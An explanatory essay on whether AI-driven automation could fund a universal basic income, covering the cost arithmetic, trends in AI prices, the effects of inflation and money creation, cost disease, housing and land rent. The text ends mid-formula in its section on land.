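# Could AI-driven automation sustain a universal basic income, and how might an economy move from wages to transfers?

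## What a basic income costs today and why automation might change that

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of income or work. As early as 1797, Thomas Paine proposed giving every citizen a lump sum funded by a tax on inherited land, and Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in 1967 that a "guaranteed income" would abolish poverty directly, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. Interest has returned over the past decade because several of the people who build and finance artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to take over most paid work and to produce so much, so cheaply, that a government could easily pay everyone an income.

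A basic income is very expensive at today's prices and output. How expensive depends partly on what one counts as a cost, which is easiest to see by comparing a UBI with the policy most similar to it.

### Basic income and the negative income tax

A negative income tax is a payment that shrinks as earnings rise, so well-paid people get nothing. With matching tax rates, each person ends up with the same net income as they would under a universal payment.

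Suppose a government pays each person $12,000 a year and takes 30 percent of whatever each person earns. Someone with no earnings has $12,000 to live on. Someone who earns $40,000 pays exactly $12,000 in tax, so the payment and the tax cancel, and the scheme leaves that person's net income where it was. Now suppose the government runs a negative income tax instead. It guarantees $12,000 to people with no earnings and withdraws 30 cents for each dollar they earn, so it stops paying at $40,000. Beyond that point it charges 30 percent on the excess. In both cases a person who earns E dollars ends up with 12,000 + 0.7E. Here is how that works out for four people whose earnings average $40,000:

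| Earnings | UBI received | Tax paid under the UBI | Payment (+) or tax (−) under the negative income tax | Net income either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 | $82,000 |

The gross cost of the UBI is the sum of all the payments, here $48,000. The net cost counts only what people receive beyond the tax they pay into the scheme. That is $18,000, and all of it comes from the person who earns $100,000. A negative income tax appears in the government's accounts at the net figure and a UBI at the gross figure, although nobody's bank balance differs at the end of the year. (During the year there is a difference. The UBI arrives every month regardless, whereas an office that runs a negative income tax has to keep up with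 people's changing earnings.)

In 2019 the economist Daron Acemoglu objected, in a passage quoted by Quartz, that a UBI pays transfers to the same people it taxes, which he said governments should avoid. The table shows why this is only partly a problem: money that goes out to a person and comes back from the same person is not a burden in itself. But both versions need the 30 percent rate on each extra dollar of earnings, on top of the taxes that already pay for schools, pensions and defence. If the scheme discourages work, it does so through that rate and the income guarantee, which are the same under a negative income tax.

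### The bill in the United States

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that giving each person $15,000 a year would have a gross cost of more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the US federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest on its debt. Yet a person living alone on $15,000 would still be just under the poverty line, and the average retirement benefit from Social Security is more than one and a half times as large.

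A smaller scheme might pay $12,000 a year to adults only. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The transfer share, or b, is the yearly cost of the payments divided by gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year). With GDP at some $30 trillion, b is about 11 percent for this scheme and about 17 percent for the $15,000 version.

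Published cost estimates vary more than they should. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the cost of giving every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion, half of the federal budget. That would cover only about 308 million of the country's roughly 340 million people, so the gross cost is closer to $4.1 trillion. Quartz puts the cost of $10,000 a year at $3 trillion, or three-quarters of the federal budget, which fits the budget of the late 2010s. Using Bourne's budget figure, the share would now be about two-fifths.

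These are all gross costs, not tax rates. If a new tax could apply to only half of GDP, funding a transfer equal to 11 percent of GDP would require a tax rate of 22 percent.

Supporters often present a UBI as a replacement for some or all existing benefits, but a government that scrapped those benefits to help pay for it would have to cut what current recipients get, spend a great deal more in total, or do some of each. The economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whose work Dynan and colleagues cite, concluded that a UBI would send a much larger share of the money than existing programmes do to childless, non-elderly and non-disabled households, and more of it to the middle than to the poor.

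### When the wages go

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and companies. Some income of either kind is economic rent, which is income beyond what is needed for the work, land or investment to be supplied. For example, a plot in a city centre would exist even if its owner earned nothing from it, so the income from the land itself is rent. Rent matters for a basic income because a government can, in principle, tax it without reducing the supply of work, land or investment.

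If machines took over all the work of the four people in the table, and the fourth person owned the machines, output would stay at $160,000 but all of it would go to the owner. A 30 percent tax on wages would then collect nothing, while a 30 percent tax on all income would still collect $48,000, enough to keep paying everyone $12,000. The gross cost would stay the same, but the net cost would double from $18,000 to $36,000, because three people would live entirely on the payment and the owner would fund them.

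Suppose next that the machines also double output, to $320,000. A 15 percent tax would then fund the same basic income that took 30 percent before. This is the core of the case for an automated basic income, and the arithmetic is sound. But the person who used to earn $40,000 would be living on $12,000. Giving all four people $40,000 would take $160,000, half of the doubled output. Enthusiasts for automation have promised both to keep people out of poverty and to replace their old salaries, but the second requires a much higher tax.

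### The argument from automation

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Production becomes cheap. AI and robots do most of the work that people do now, so the economy can turn out far more with far less human labour.
2. The savings reach basic needs. The things a basic income has to buy, such as housing, food, energy and medical care, become easier to afford too.
3. The gains can be collected. As income moves from wages to capital and rent, governments manage to tax or own enough of it to fund the payments.
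4. The payments outlast the transition. They begin before large numbers of people lose their wages, and they continue through whatever recessions and financial trouble the change brings.
5. Voters can keep them. People who no longer have labour to sell still have enough political power to defend their income.

If all five premises hold, every person could live on a basic income indefinitely. A reader who assigns each premise an 80% probability and treats them as independent should assign the conclusion about 33%. However, the premises affect one another. Large gains in output would make taxes easier to bear, which supports the third premise and probably the fifth. The second and third can also partly substitute for each other, since a larger payment can offset a more expensive basket of goods, provided that the extra money increases the supply of whatever is scarce. But the automation that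 makes the first premise true also removes wages from the tax base and takes away workers' power to strike.

### Who makes it

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given the fullest version of this argument. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero" once powerful AI joins the workforce, and that the price of goods will follow because labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain. The title refers to the decades in which computer chips doubled in power about every two years for the same price. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years. He gave the example of a house that robots build with solar power from materials they mine on the spot. If other robots make those robots, the house costs little more than the rent of the machines. But the example assumes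 "land you already own", and in many cities land is a large part of the price. Altman conceded that American housing, healthcare and college had become more expensive while televisions became cheaper, and that redistribution alone would not work if those costs kept rising.

To collect the gains, Altman proposed a national fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years, then subtracted 15 percent for the effect of the tax, leaving $136 trillion. A levy of 2.5 percent on that raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. He expected this money to buy much more than it would have in 2021, because technology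 would have cut prices in the meantime.

To manage the transition, Altman proposed starting small payments soon but applying the full rates only once GDP had grown by half. This protects growth, but AI may become good enough to replace office workers before it is good enough to raise output very much, a risk the writer Martin Ford described to Quartz. Unemployment would then rise before GDP did, and under Altman's schedule people would need the payments most while they were still small.

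Altman has since become less enthusiastic about cash payments. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he was still "kind of excited" about a UBI but would rather have an ownership share in whatever AI creates. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him as preferring "universal basic wealth". By May 2026 he no longer thought that fixed cash payments would be enough on their own, as Knight (2026) reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* (Weeks) quotes him calling for "collective ownership" of company shares or of compute, the processing capacity that AI runs on. Such schemes are known as universal basic capital, and they give each person income-earning assets instead of, or as well as, cash. His change of mind is smaller than it sounds, because the fund he proposed in 2021 would already have paid out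 partly in shares. OpenAI published its own policy ideas in April 2026, which Goldman (2026) covered in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in 2017 that society would have no choice about a basic income, and he now speaks of a "universal high income". In April 2026 he recommended federal cheques as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, in a post that Rajan quotes. In an earlier post he said that everyone would have the best medical care, food, housing and transport. At the White House in September 2026 he told reporters that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. One reporter replied that people without a job would not get it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Musk was talking about what machines could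 produce, while the reporter was talking about who could pay for it. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, Musk has said little about how the scheme would work, except that the money would usually come from the government, without conditions.

Others defend parts of the argument. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, defends the first two premises in *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026), arguing that cheaper labour makes everything cheaper because labour goes into the cost of virtually everything. This holds for the part of a price that pays for labour, but doesn't cover the part that pays for land. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla focuses more on the third premise. He expects labour's part of the economy to "decline sharply" and asks, in a statement that Dynan and colleagues quote,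 whether the United States should stop taxing capital gains more lightly than ordinary income. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary, and he expects fast growth to "create the tax base" for it, as Hogg (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

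Bourne thinks people will move to other work as machines take over particular tasks, because comparative advantage persists as AI improves. Even if machines are better at everything, it is still efficient to leave people the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. This is an objection to the need for a basic income more than to its affordability. If Bourne is right and wages hold up, fewer people will depend on the payments and the government will have more wages to tax.

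### Three meanings of "sustainable"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "sustain" for separate tests. The first is physical. An economy can sustain a basic income in real terms if it produces enough each year to supply everyone with the basic basket, the fixed set of goods and services that the income should buy, and to replace its worn-out machines. By the crude measure of total output, the United States already passes, since it produces about $90,000 per person, six times the $15,000 payment. But that output depends on people working, and a payment generous enough to draw many of them out of their jobs would shrink it. Automation would make output depend less on their work. Dynan and colleagues observe that if jobs are permanently scarce, a fall in the supply of labour may not trouble policymakers much.

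A separate test is whether the government can balance its budget, with revenue covering the payments year after year and debt growing no faster than the economy. A government can pass this test while recipients go short, if the payments bid up rents on a fixed number of flats. It can also fail when the economy produces plenty, if income has moved to owners it cannot tax. Falling prices would make sustainability harder to measure. Altman suggested in March 2026 that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", as Fortune (2026) reported. A payment fixed in dollars would then take a growing share of GDP even while it bought more each year.

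Finally, a basic income needs lasting political support, which neither output nor revenue guarantees. Altman expected his fund to be so popular that people would keep voting themselves more money, and he wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax. The economist Ioana Marinescu had the opposite worry. She told Rogelberg she was worried that the people who do well out of AI will then ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

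## How cheaper production would make a basic income easier to afford

At today's output, paying every American $15,000 a year would take about 17 percent of GDP. Automation can lower that share by raising output per person, or by lowering the price of the things a basic income buys relative to everything else. Adding a general fall in prices as a further gain, as people often do, counts the rise in output twice.

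### The transfer share

The yearly cost of the payments, per person, is the quantity of goods and services in the basic basket times the basket's price. GDP per person is the quantity of everything the economy produces per head times the average price of it all. Dividing the cost by GDP gives the transfer share:

b = (basket quantity × relative price of the basket) / real GDP per head

The relative price is the basket's price divided by the average price of all output. If we measure quantities in today's dollars, the relative price today is 1. Here is what happens to b in a few simple cases:

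| Case | Cost of the basket | GDP per head | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $15,000 | $90,000 | 16.7% |
| Real output doubles, prices stay the same | $15,000 | $180,000 | 8.3% |
| Real output doubles, all prices halve | $7,500 | $90,000 | 8.3% |
| Real output stays the same, all prices halve | $7,500 | $45,000 | 16.7% |
| Real output doubles, the basket's relative price rises 30% | $19,500 | $180,000 | 10.8% |

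When output doubles, b falls to 8.3 percent whether incomes double at the old prices or stay the same while prices halve. Halving b once for cheaper goods and again for economic growth counts the same gain twice and gives 4.2 percent, which is too low. Altman's 2021 proposal relied on company and land values doubling in dollars over ten years while prices fell steeply. Those assumptions are consistent but demanding, because if prices halved in that time, the real value of those assets would have to quadruple.

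Cheaper production doesn't change b if output stays the same. Suppose firms replace half their workers, the people they lay off find no other work, and all prices halve. The basket then costs half as much, but everything the government could tax is also worth half as much.

Besides growth, the share of output needed to fund a basic income that buys a fixed basket of goods and services depends only on the basket's price relative to prices in general. If output doubles and this relative price stays the same, the share falls by half. If the relative price rises by 30 percent, the share still falls by 35 percent, and the relative price would have to double to prevent any fall. Housing and care are the parts of the basket most likely to raise its relative price.

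Ordinary growth has already made a fixed basket much easier to afford. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist, who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, cites a calculation he made with the economist Jack Rossbach. They found that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have cost over 9 percent of GDP half a century ago and would cost 2.67 percent today. These figures are far below 17 percent because they are net costs. They have also fallen faster than b would, because more people pay back their whole payment in tax as earnings rise. However, the official poverty line rises with consumer prices, not with living standards. If the payment had to keep up with average income, growth would not lower b.

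### From cheaper labour to cheaper products

Suppose a factory sells a product for $100 and spends $30 on its own workers, $50 on materials and parts, and $20 on everything else. If its suppliers divide their revenue the same way, and so do their suppliers, wages along the whole supply chain account for $60 of the price ($30 + $15 + $7.50 and so on). Suppose also that half of the other $40 pays for machines and half for energy, land and profit.

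If automation removes 90 percent of the labour at every stage, the price can fall by at most 54 percent, because 90 percent of 60 is 54. The machines that do the work also cost something. If they cost $10 per product, the price falls by 44 percent:

| Stage | Wages | Machines and computing | Energy, land and profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $60 | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| The factory automates its own work | $33 | $25 | $20 | $78 |
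| Its suppliers automate too | $6 | $30 | $20 | $56 |
| Robots make the machines at half the cost | $6 | $15 | $20 | $41 |

A company that automates alone gets only about half of the possible saving, because the rest of the labour goes into producing what it buys. The fall in price also depends heavily on the last step, in which machines make machines. As production uses fewer workers, machines become the largest cost, so making them cheaply matters more than removing the last few workers.

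After that, the price depends on the cost of energy, land and raw materials. ECAEF's *Not even robots can make Universal Basic Income work*, an analysis from a free-market foundation, makes this its main objection to Musk. It argues that robots might supply unlimited labour, but a fleet of cars would still need lithium, cobalt and steel, and the factories would still need a power grid. In the example, if energy, land and profit stay at $20, the price cannot fall by more than four-fifths. The $20 could shrink, since robots can also dig mines and install solar panels, and ECAEF accepts that AI could make mining more efficient. The $20 could also grow if a much larger economy competes for the same sites and ores. These costs limit how far prices can fall, but the objection gives no reason to think prices are already close to that limit.

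Compute may be another limit. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to what the compute needed to do the same job could earn in its best other use. The same reasoning applies to prices. If chips are scarce and can earn a great deal designing drugs, using them to run a call centre will be expensive even if the chips were cheap to make.

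### The falling price of AI

For work that software can do, the price of AI services is a large part of the machine cost, and by some measures it has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the price of reaching fixed levels of performance on six benchmarks over three years and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

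Newer models often produce much more text before they answer, so the price per token (the small unit of text by which AI companies charge) can fall while the price of an answer does not. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a full benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A firm can therefore save a lot if last year's level of ability is enough for its task, but it may pay more than before if it needs the newest model.

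Both studies focus on the cheapest models that reach a given score, but prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index built from 21,024 list prices, adjusted for the models' ability, and finds that prices fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. The entire fall came from better models arriving at similar prices, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which weights models by how much people use them, puts the fall at 71 percent a year from February 2024 to October 2026. It also finds that models already on sale did not get cheaper.

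For a basic income to become easier to afford, finished work has to get cheaper. Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but the data were thin because they relied on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses. Zhu also notes that Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate a thirteenfold yearly fall since 2023.

The economist Ara Kharazian uses data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, to track what American businesses pay for AI. Their average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers switching to cheaper models. Total spending has still risen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late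 2025, although the price of a token had dropped more than 90 percent since 2023. The economist Torsten Slok called this the Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper but people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

Few companies have turned any of this into lower costs. In May 2026 the Richmond Fed (2026) discussed a survey of 750 American firms, well over half of which had invested in AI in 2025. It said that the firms had not yet reduced their costs. Finance chiefs told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they invested mostly to make production more efficient and workers more productive, rather than to cut costs. The lack of savings should not worry supporters of a basic income very much, because getting more output from the same staff lowers b just as well as making the same output for less, and it avoids the case in which everything gets cheaper but nobody produces more.

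### When sellers keep the saving

A seller whose costs fall has little reason to cut its price unless a rival might undercut it. Suppose only one company knows how to make the $100 product for $56. It can charge $99, which saves customers $1, take most of the market from its competitors, and keep $43 per sale as extra profit.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how competition among AI producers affects prices, wages and output. In the model, AI can perfectly replace some workers, so as long as firms use both, AI and those workers must cost the same for the same work. If many companies make AI, better technology lowers both its price and those workers' wages. A monopolist makes less AI and charges more for it. Fewer people then lose their jobs and wages fall less, but total output is lower, so there is less to redistribute.

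Profits are part of GDP, so market power does not necessarily raise b. If every seller raised its markup equally, the basket's relative price and real output could both stay the same, leaving b unchanged. A larger share of income would go to profits, so funding the basic income would depend more on how well the government can tax them. Market power raises b when it holds back output, as in Jackson and Kanik's model, or when it is strongest among companies that sell what is in the basket.

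Some AI companies seem to be keeping a large part of their savings. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from about 38 to about 70 percent in a year. Its cost per dollar of sales therefore fell from about 62 cents to about 30. Had Anthropic kept its old margin and sold the same mix of services, it could have roughly halved its prices. Competition may still force it to cut them. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic, which charges nearly twice as much as OpenAI, probably has some pricing power but that its edge "is wearing down". OpenAI has cut the price of one of its models by 80 percent.

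Cheaper technology can even raise some prices. For example, a law firm might have 10 clients who would pay up to $1,000 an hour and 30 who would pay up to $500, each of whom needs one hour. An hour costs the firm $100. At $500 it serves all 40 and earns $16,000 in profit, while at $1,000 it would serve only 10 and earn $9,000, so it charges $500. If AI then lets cheaper firms handle the simpler cases and the 30 clients leave, the firm's most profitable price becomes $1,000. Its profit falls to $9,000, and its 10 remaining clients pay twice as much as before.

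Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, think something like this is happening in American law. In 2025 the largest firms' revenue grew 13 percent although their billable hours were nearly flat, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. The researchers work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, and they acknowledge that much of the shift between firms began before generative AI. They also found a gain for ordinary people that price statistics would miss. Someone represented themselves in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. Free drafting help is a very large price cut for a person who used to go without a lawyer because of the cost, although it does not guarantee that the case goes well.

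There is less evidence on ordinary shops and factories. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), a study of algorithmic pricing, found that in one of its treatments prices moved by less than the cost reduction it had imposed. In a survey of American finance chiefs in May and June 2026, two-thirds said higher oil prices had raised their unit costs, but only one-third said the increase had affected the prices they charged (CFO Brew, 2026). Firms that absorb part of a cost increase may also keep part of a saving, but the survey is weak evidence for this because prices may not respond to both in the same way.

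### Why the gains may not look like falling prices

Even with fierce competition, the average price of goods would probably keep rising, because central banks aim for some inflation. The US Federal Reserve's target is 2 percent a year. If automation pushed inflation below that, the Fed would cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, and keep them low until inflation returned to 2 percent. Money incomes would then grow by roughly 2 percent plus the growth in real output.

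Suppose real output per head doubles over ten years while prices rise 2 percent a year. The $15,000 basket would then cost about $18,300, and GDP per head would rise from $90,000 to about $219,000. The transfer share would be 8.3 percent, the same as if prices had halved. But a payment fixed at $15,000 would buy more each year if prices were falling, without a vote to increase it. With 2 percent inflation it buys less each year, and the gains from automation go first to whoever receives the higher money incomes. If those people are mainly owners of capital, others benefit only when the government raises the payment.

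An inflation target also makes differences between prices more visible. If half of all spending goes on things that get 3 percent cheaper each year, prices for the other half have to rise 7 percent for average inflation to be 2 percent. A household that spends most of its payment on rent could reasonably conclude that automation was making life more expensive.

*A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, a blog post by elsiejang1, recommends that central banks instead target nominal GDP, the total amount of money spent on output. If the target were growth of 4 percent a year and AI raised real output by 6 percent, prices would fall by about 2 percent. elsiejang1 argues that this would be harmless because incomes would still be rising in dollars, so people could keep paying their debts. Total income would rise, but a borrower who had lost their wages would still owe the same number of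 dollars on their mortgage, and growth in someone else's profits wouldn't help them pay it. The plan therefore works best if the basic income is already in place.

### Can output outrun the money?

In his April 2026 post recommending federal cheques, Musk also claimed that they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*). In June he predicted that the United States could even have deflation, but again did not explain where the money for the payments would come from (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*).

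Musk's claim rests on the quantity theory of money, which Fortune (2022) summarised in a profile of the economist Steve Hanke. The theory starts from the equation MV = PQ, where M is the amount of money, V is how often each dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Q is real output. If V is constant, prices rise when money grows faster than output and fall when it grows more slowly. Most central banks now set policy through interest rates and pay less attention to M, but the equation is a fair way to test Musk's argument on its own terms.

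The effect on prices depends heavily on how the government pays for a basic income. If it taxes some people to pay others, the money supply does not grow, so output does not have to grow to offset new money. Prices could still rise somewhat, because people with low incomes tend to spend more of each extra dollar than the people who pay the tax, but the central bank can counter that by raising interest rates. Borrowing from savers also leaves the money supply unchanged, at least at first. Ye and Benzell, in *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, modelled a basic income of up to 5.1 percent of American GDP, funded by debt for 20 years and by progressive income taxes after that.

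Musk's claim is relevant only if the government creates the money to pay for a basic income. American broad money, which is mostly cash and bank deposits, equals roughly three-quarters of a year's GDP. Creating enough to pay everyone $15,000 would add 16.7 percent of GDP to broad money in the first year, increasing it by about 22 percent. If output grew by 2 percent and the velocity of money (V) stayed constant, prices would rise by nearly 20 percent.

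Musk expects machines to make output "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's, as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. If output grew a thousandfold and the payment stayed at $15,000, the new money created to fund it would be tiny compared with the economy and would hardly affect prices. But Musk is promising a high income, which presumably means one that rises with output. If the payments stay at 16.7 percent of GDP, the government has to expand the money supply by about 22 percent every year, however rich the country becomes. Prices then stay level only while output also grows by 22 percent a year, and inflation begins once growth falls below that rate.

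The same calculation gives the amount of new money a government could safely pay out. With real growth of 2 percent and an inflation target of 2 percent, the money supply can grow by about 4 percent a year. The new money would equal 3 percent of GDP, or $2,700 a person. If real growth reached 10 percent, it would equal 9 percent of GDP, enough to cover the whole $15,000 basket once output had doubled. So Musk's idea could work for as long as an AI boom lasted. Even then, the government would need to claim all of the growth in broad money, most of which banks now create when they lend.

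Widerquist similarly calls Musk's prediction possible but "wishful thinking", and says that nobody can rely on it year after year. He says the government would eventually have to tax wealthier people so that they spend less and leave more for everyone else to buy. ECAEF expects rising prices to make the payments worthless, but it assumes that a basic income adds to the money supply, which a tax-financed one does not.

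Pratyush Rai, who runs the AI company Merlin, raised a problem that taxes do not solve. In a post quoted by Fox Business, he wrote that if everyone gets a high income, everyone will be "competing for the same houses, land, schools". Houses, land and schools could then become more expensive relative to other things, even without general inflation.

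## Housing, care and other things that may not get cheaper

The exceptions Rai names, houses, land and schools, are the hard cases for the second premise, that the savings from automation reach basic needs. Most products could become far cheaper without helping people on a basic income much, if those people spend most of their money on the exceptions.

### A household budget

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Housing took 33.9 percent, transport 16.5 percent, food 13.0 percent, healthcare 7.9 percent and education 1.9 percent. Poorer households spend a larger share on housing. The poorest fifth spent an average of $35,046 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). The yearly changes that Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report from the same survey imply that housing took about $14,700 of this, or 42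 percent, and healthcare and education roughly another 12 percent.

Suppose automation halves the price of everything except those three items, and housing then becomes 40 percent more expensive. If each household spends 100 today, its budget changes as follows:

| | Housing | Healthcare and education | All else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average household today | 34 | 10 | 56 | 100 |
| "All else" halves in price | 34 | 10 | 28 | 72 |
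| Housing also rises 40% | 48 | 10 | 28 | 86 |
| Poorest fifth today | 42 | 12 | 46 | 100 |
| "All else" halves in price | 42 | 12 | 23 | 77 |
| Housing also rises 40% | 59 | 12 | 23 | 94 |

The poorest fifth save 23 on cheaper goods but lose 17 of that to higher housing costs. A 55 percent rise in housing costs would cancel their entire saving, while it would take an 82 percent rise to do the same for the average household.

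If the average household's spending represents the whole economy, prices in general fall to 86 but the price of the poorest fifth's basket falls only to 94, a rise of about 10 percent relative to prices in general. A doubling of real output would then cut the transfer share by 45 percent instead of 50, which is still a large reduction, though smaller than enthusiasts expect.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. The official housing category includes about $10,200 for electricity, furniture, cleaning supplies and similar things, which automation could well make cheaper. Shelter alone costs the average household $17,626, or 21.5 percent of its spending. If, within housing, only shelter rose by 40 percent and the rest halved in price along with other goods, the average budget would fall to 74. But the healthcare figure leaves out what employers and governments pay. Americans who lose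 their jobs to automation may also lose their employer's insurance, and would then have to pay the employer's share themselves.

Past price rises give some reason to worry. *Squeezing the Budget Report* (2026), by the advocacy group NWLC, used official data to calculate that the costs of housing, transport, healthcare and child care had risen far faster than those of all other items combined. Transport still relies on human labour because people repair cars, even though factories full of robots build them. Household spending on vehicle insurance rose 12.3 percent in 2024, which Meyers and colleagues attribute partly to more expensive repairs and a shortage of mechanics.

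### Cost disease

Mechanics' work is one example of what economists call cost disease, in which the relative price of a service rises because its productivity grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere. William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s.

Suppose workers in an economy either make goods or provide care, and an hour of work produces one unit of goods or one hour of care. The two then cost the same. If factories become ten times as productive, competition for staff pushes factory wages up from one unit of goods an hour to ten. Care homes have to match that wage or lose their carers, but a carer still provides only one hour of care per hour of work, so the price of an hour of care rises from one unit of goods to ten.

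| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 50 | 9 |
| Workers providing care | 50 | 91 |
| Units of goods produced | 50 | 91 |
| Hours of care provided | 50 | 91 |
| Price of an hour of care, in units of goods | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all spending that goes on care | 50% | 91% |

A tenfold improvement in factory productivity has raised total output by only 82 percent. However much further productivity improves, total output can never exceed twice its original level, because nearly all 100 people would be working as carers as it approached that limit.

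The result depends on people refusing to accept extra goods in place of care. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another, and in this example it is zero. Whenever it is below one, the scarcer thing takes a growing share of income as the other becomes plentiful.

Anyone with a job can afford as much care as before, since an hour of it still costs an hour's wages. A basic income also becomes easier to fund. If it has to buy each person 0.2 units of goods and 0.2 hours of care, it costs 40 percent of GDP at the start and 22 percent after the factories improve. Further progress in factories cannot bring it below 20 percent, because that share pays the carers' wages.

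The same thing can happen with any task that machines cannot do and that people will not go without. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a case where AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and AI's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why by imagining a desert where a few people own the oases and sell water at a high price. If they all dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, they sell far more water but earn less from it, because the price falls by even more.

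Severe cost disease and mass unemployment are unlikely to happen together. Care becomes expensive because carers could earn more elsewhere. If machines take the other jobs, former office workers will compete for care work and hold its wages down. A basic income would push those wages up, because people who can live without a job will want more money to work nights in a nursing home.

In countries where the government provides care and schooling, the higher cost falls on the public budget. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) argues that public services use more labour than market production, so their unit cost rises as labour becomes more expensive relative to capital. A basic income would then compete with hospitals and schools for the same revenue.

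### Machines that can care, teach and build

Cost disease ends if machines learn to do these jobs too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models two opposing effects. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, those tasks take a smaller share of income, as Baumol's reasoning predicts. But machines also take over new tasks, and in the model this second effect outweighs the first, even during the transition, because machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already do. That condition would fail if AI got ten times better at writing software for every small improvement at lifting patients.

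Much of teaching and medicine consists of reading, talking and judgement, and AI for that kind of work has become much cheaper. Automating tasks such as washing a patient or fitting a pipe requires a robot that is dexterous, safe and cheap. Growiec and colleagues think physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. The case that care and building will become cheap therefore still rests more on models and progress in office work than on results from hospital wards and building sites.

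Partial automation would lower costs for a while. If software took over the third of a nurse's hours that goes on records and ordering, nursing would become up to a third cheaper. Nurses would still work the remaining hours, so the cost of those hours would rise with wages. If wages rose 3 percent a year faster than prices, even a one-third saving would be gone after about 14 years, unless machines had taken over more of the work by then. Some people will also want a human teacher or carer even when a machine is just as good. That preference would preserve part of the cost disease while it lasted, though a basic income need not cover the human service.

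### Land

Better machines cannot add land to the middle of a city. If everyone's income rises and the amount of land there stays the same, people can bid against each other until the extra money goes to rent.

They will not necessarily do so, because they may prefer to spend the money on something else. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a simple condition from a model with an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a third good that stands for all other resources:

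total land rent = k × (M − S)

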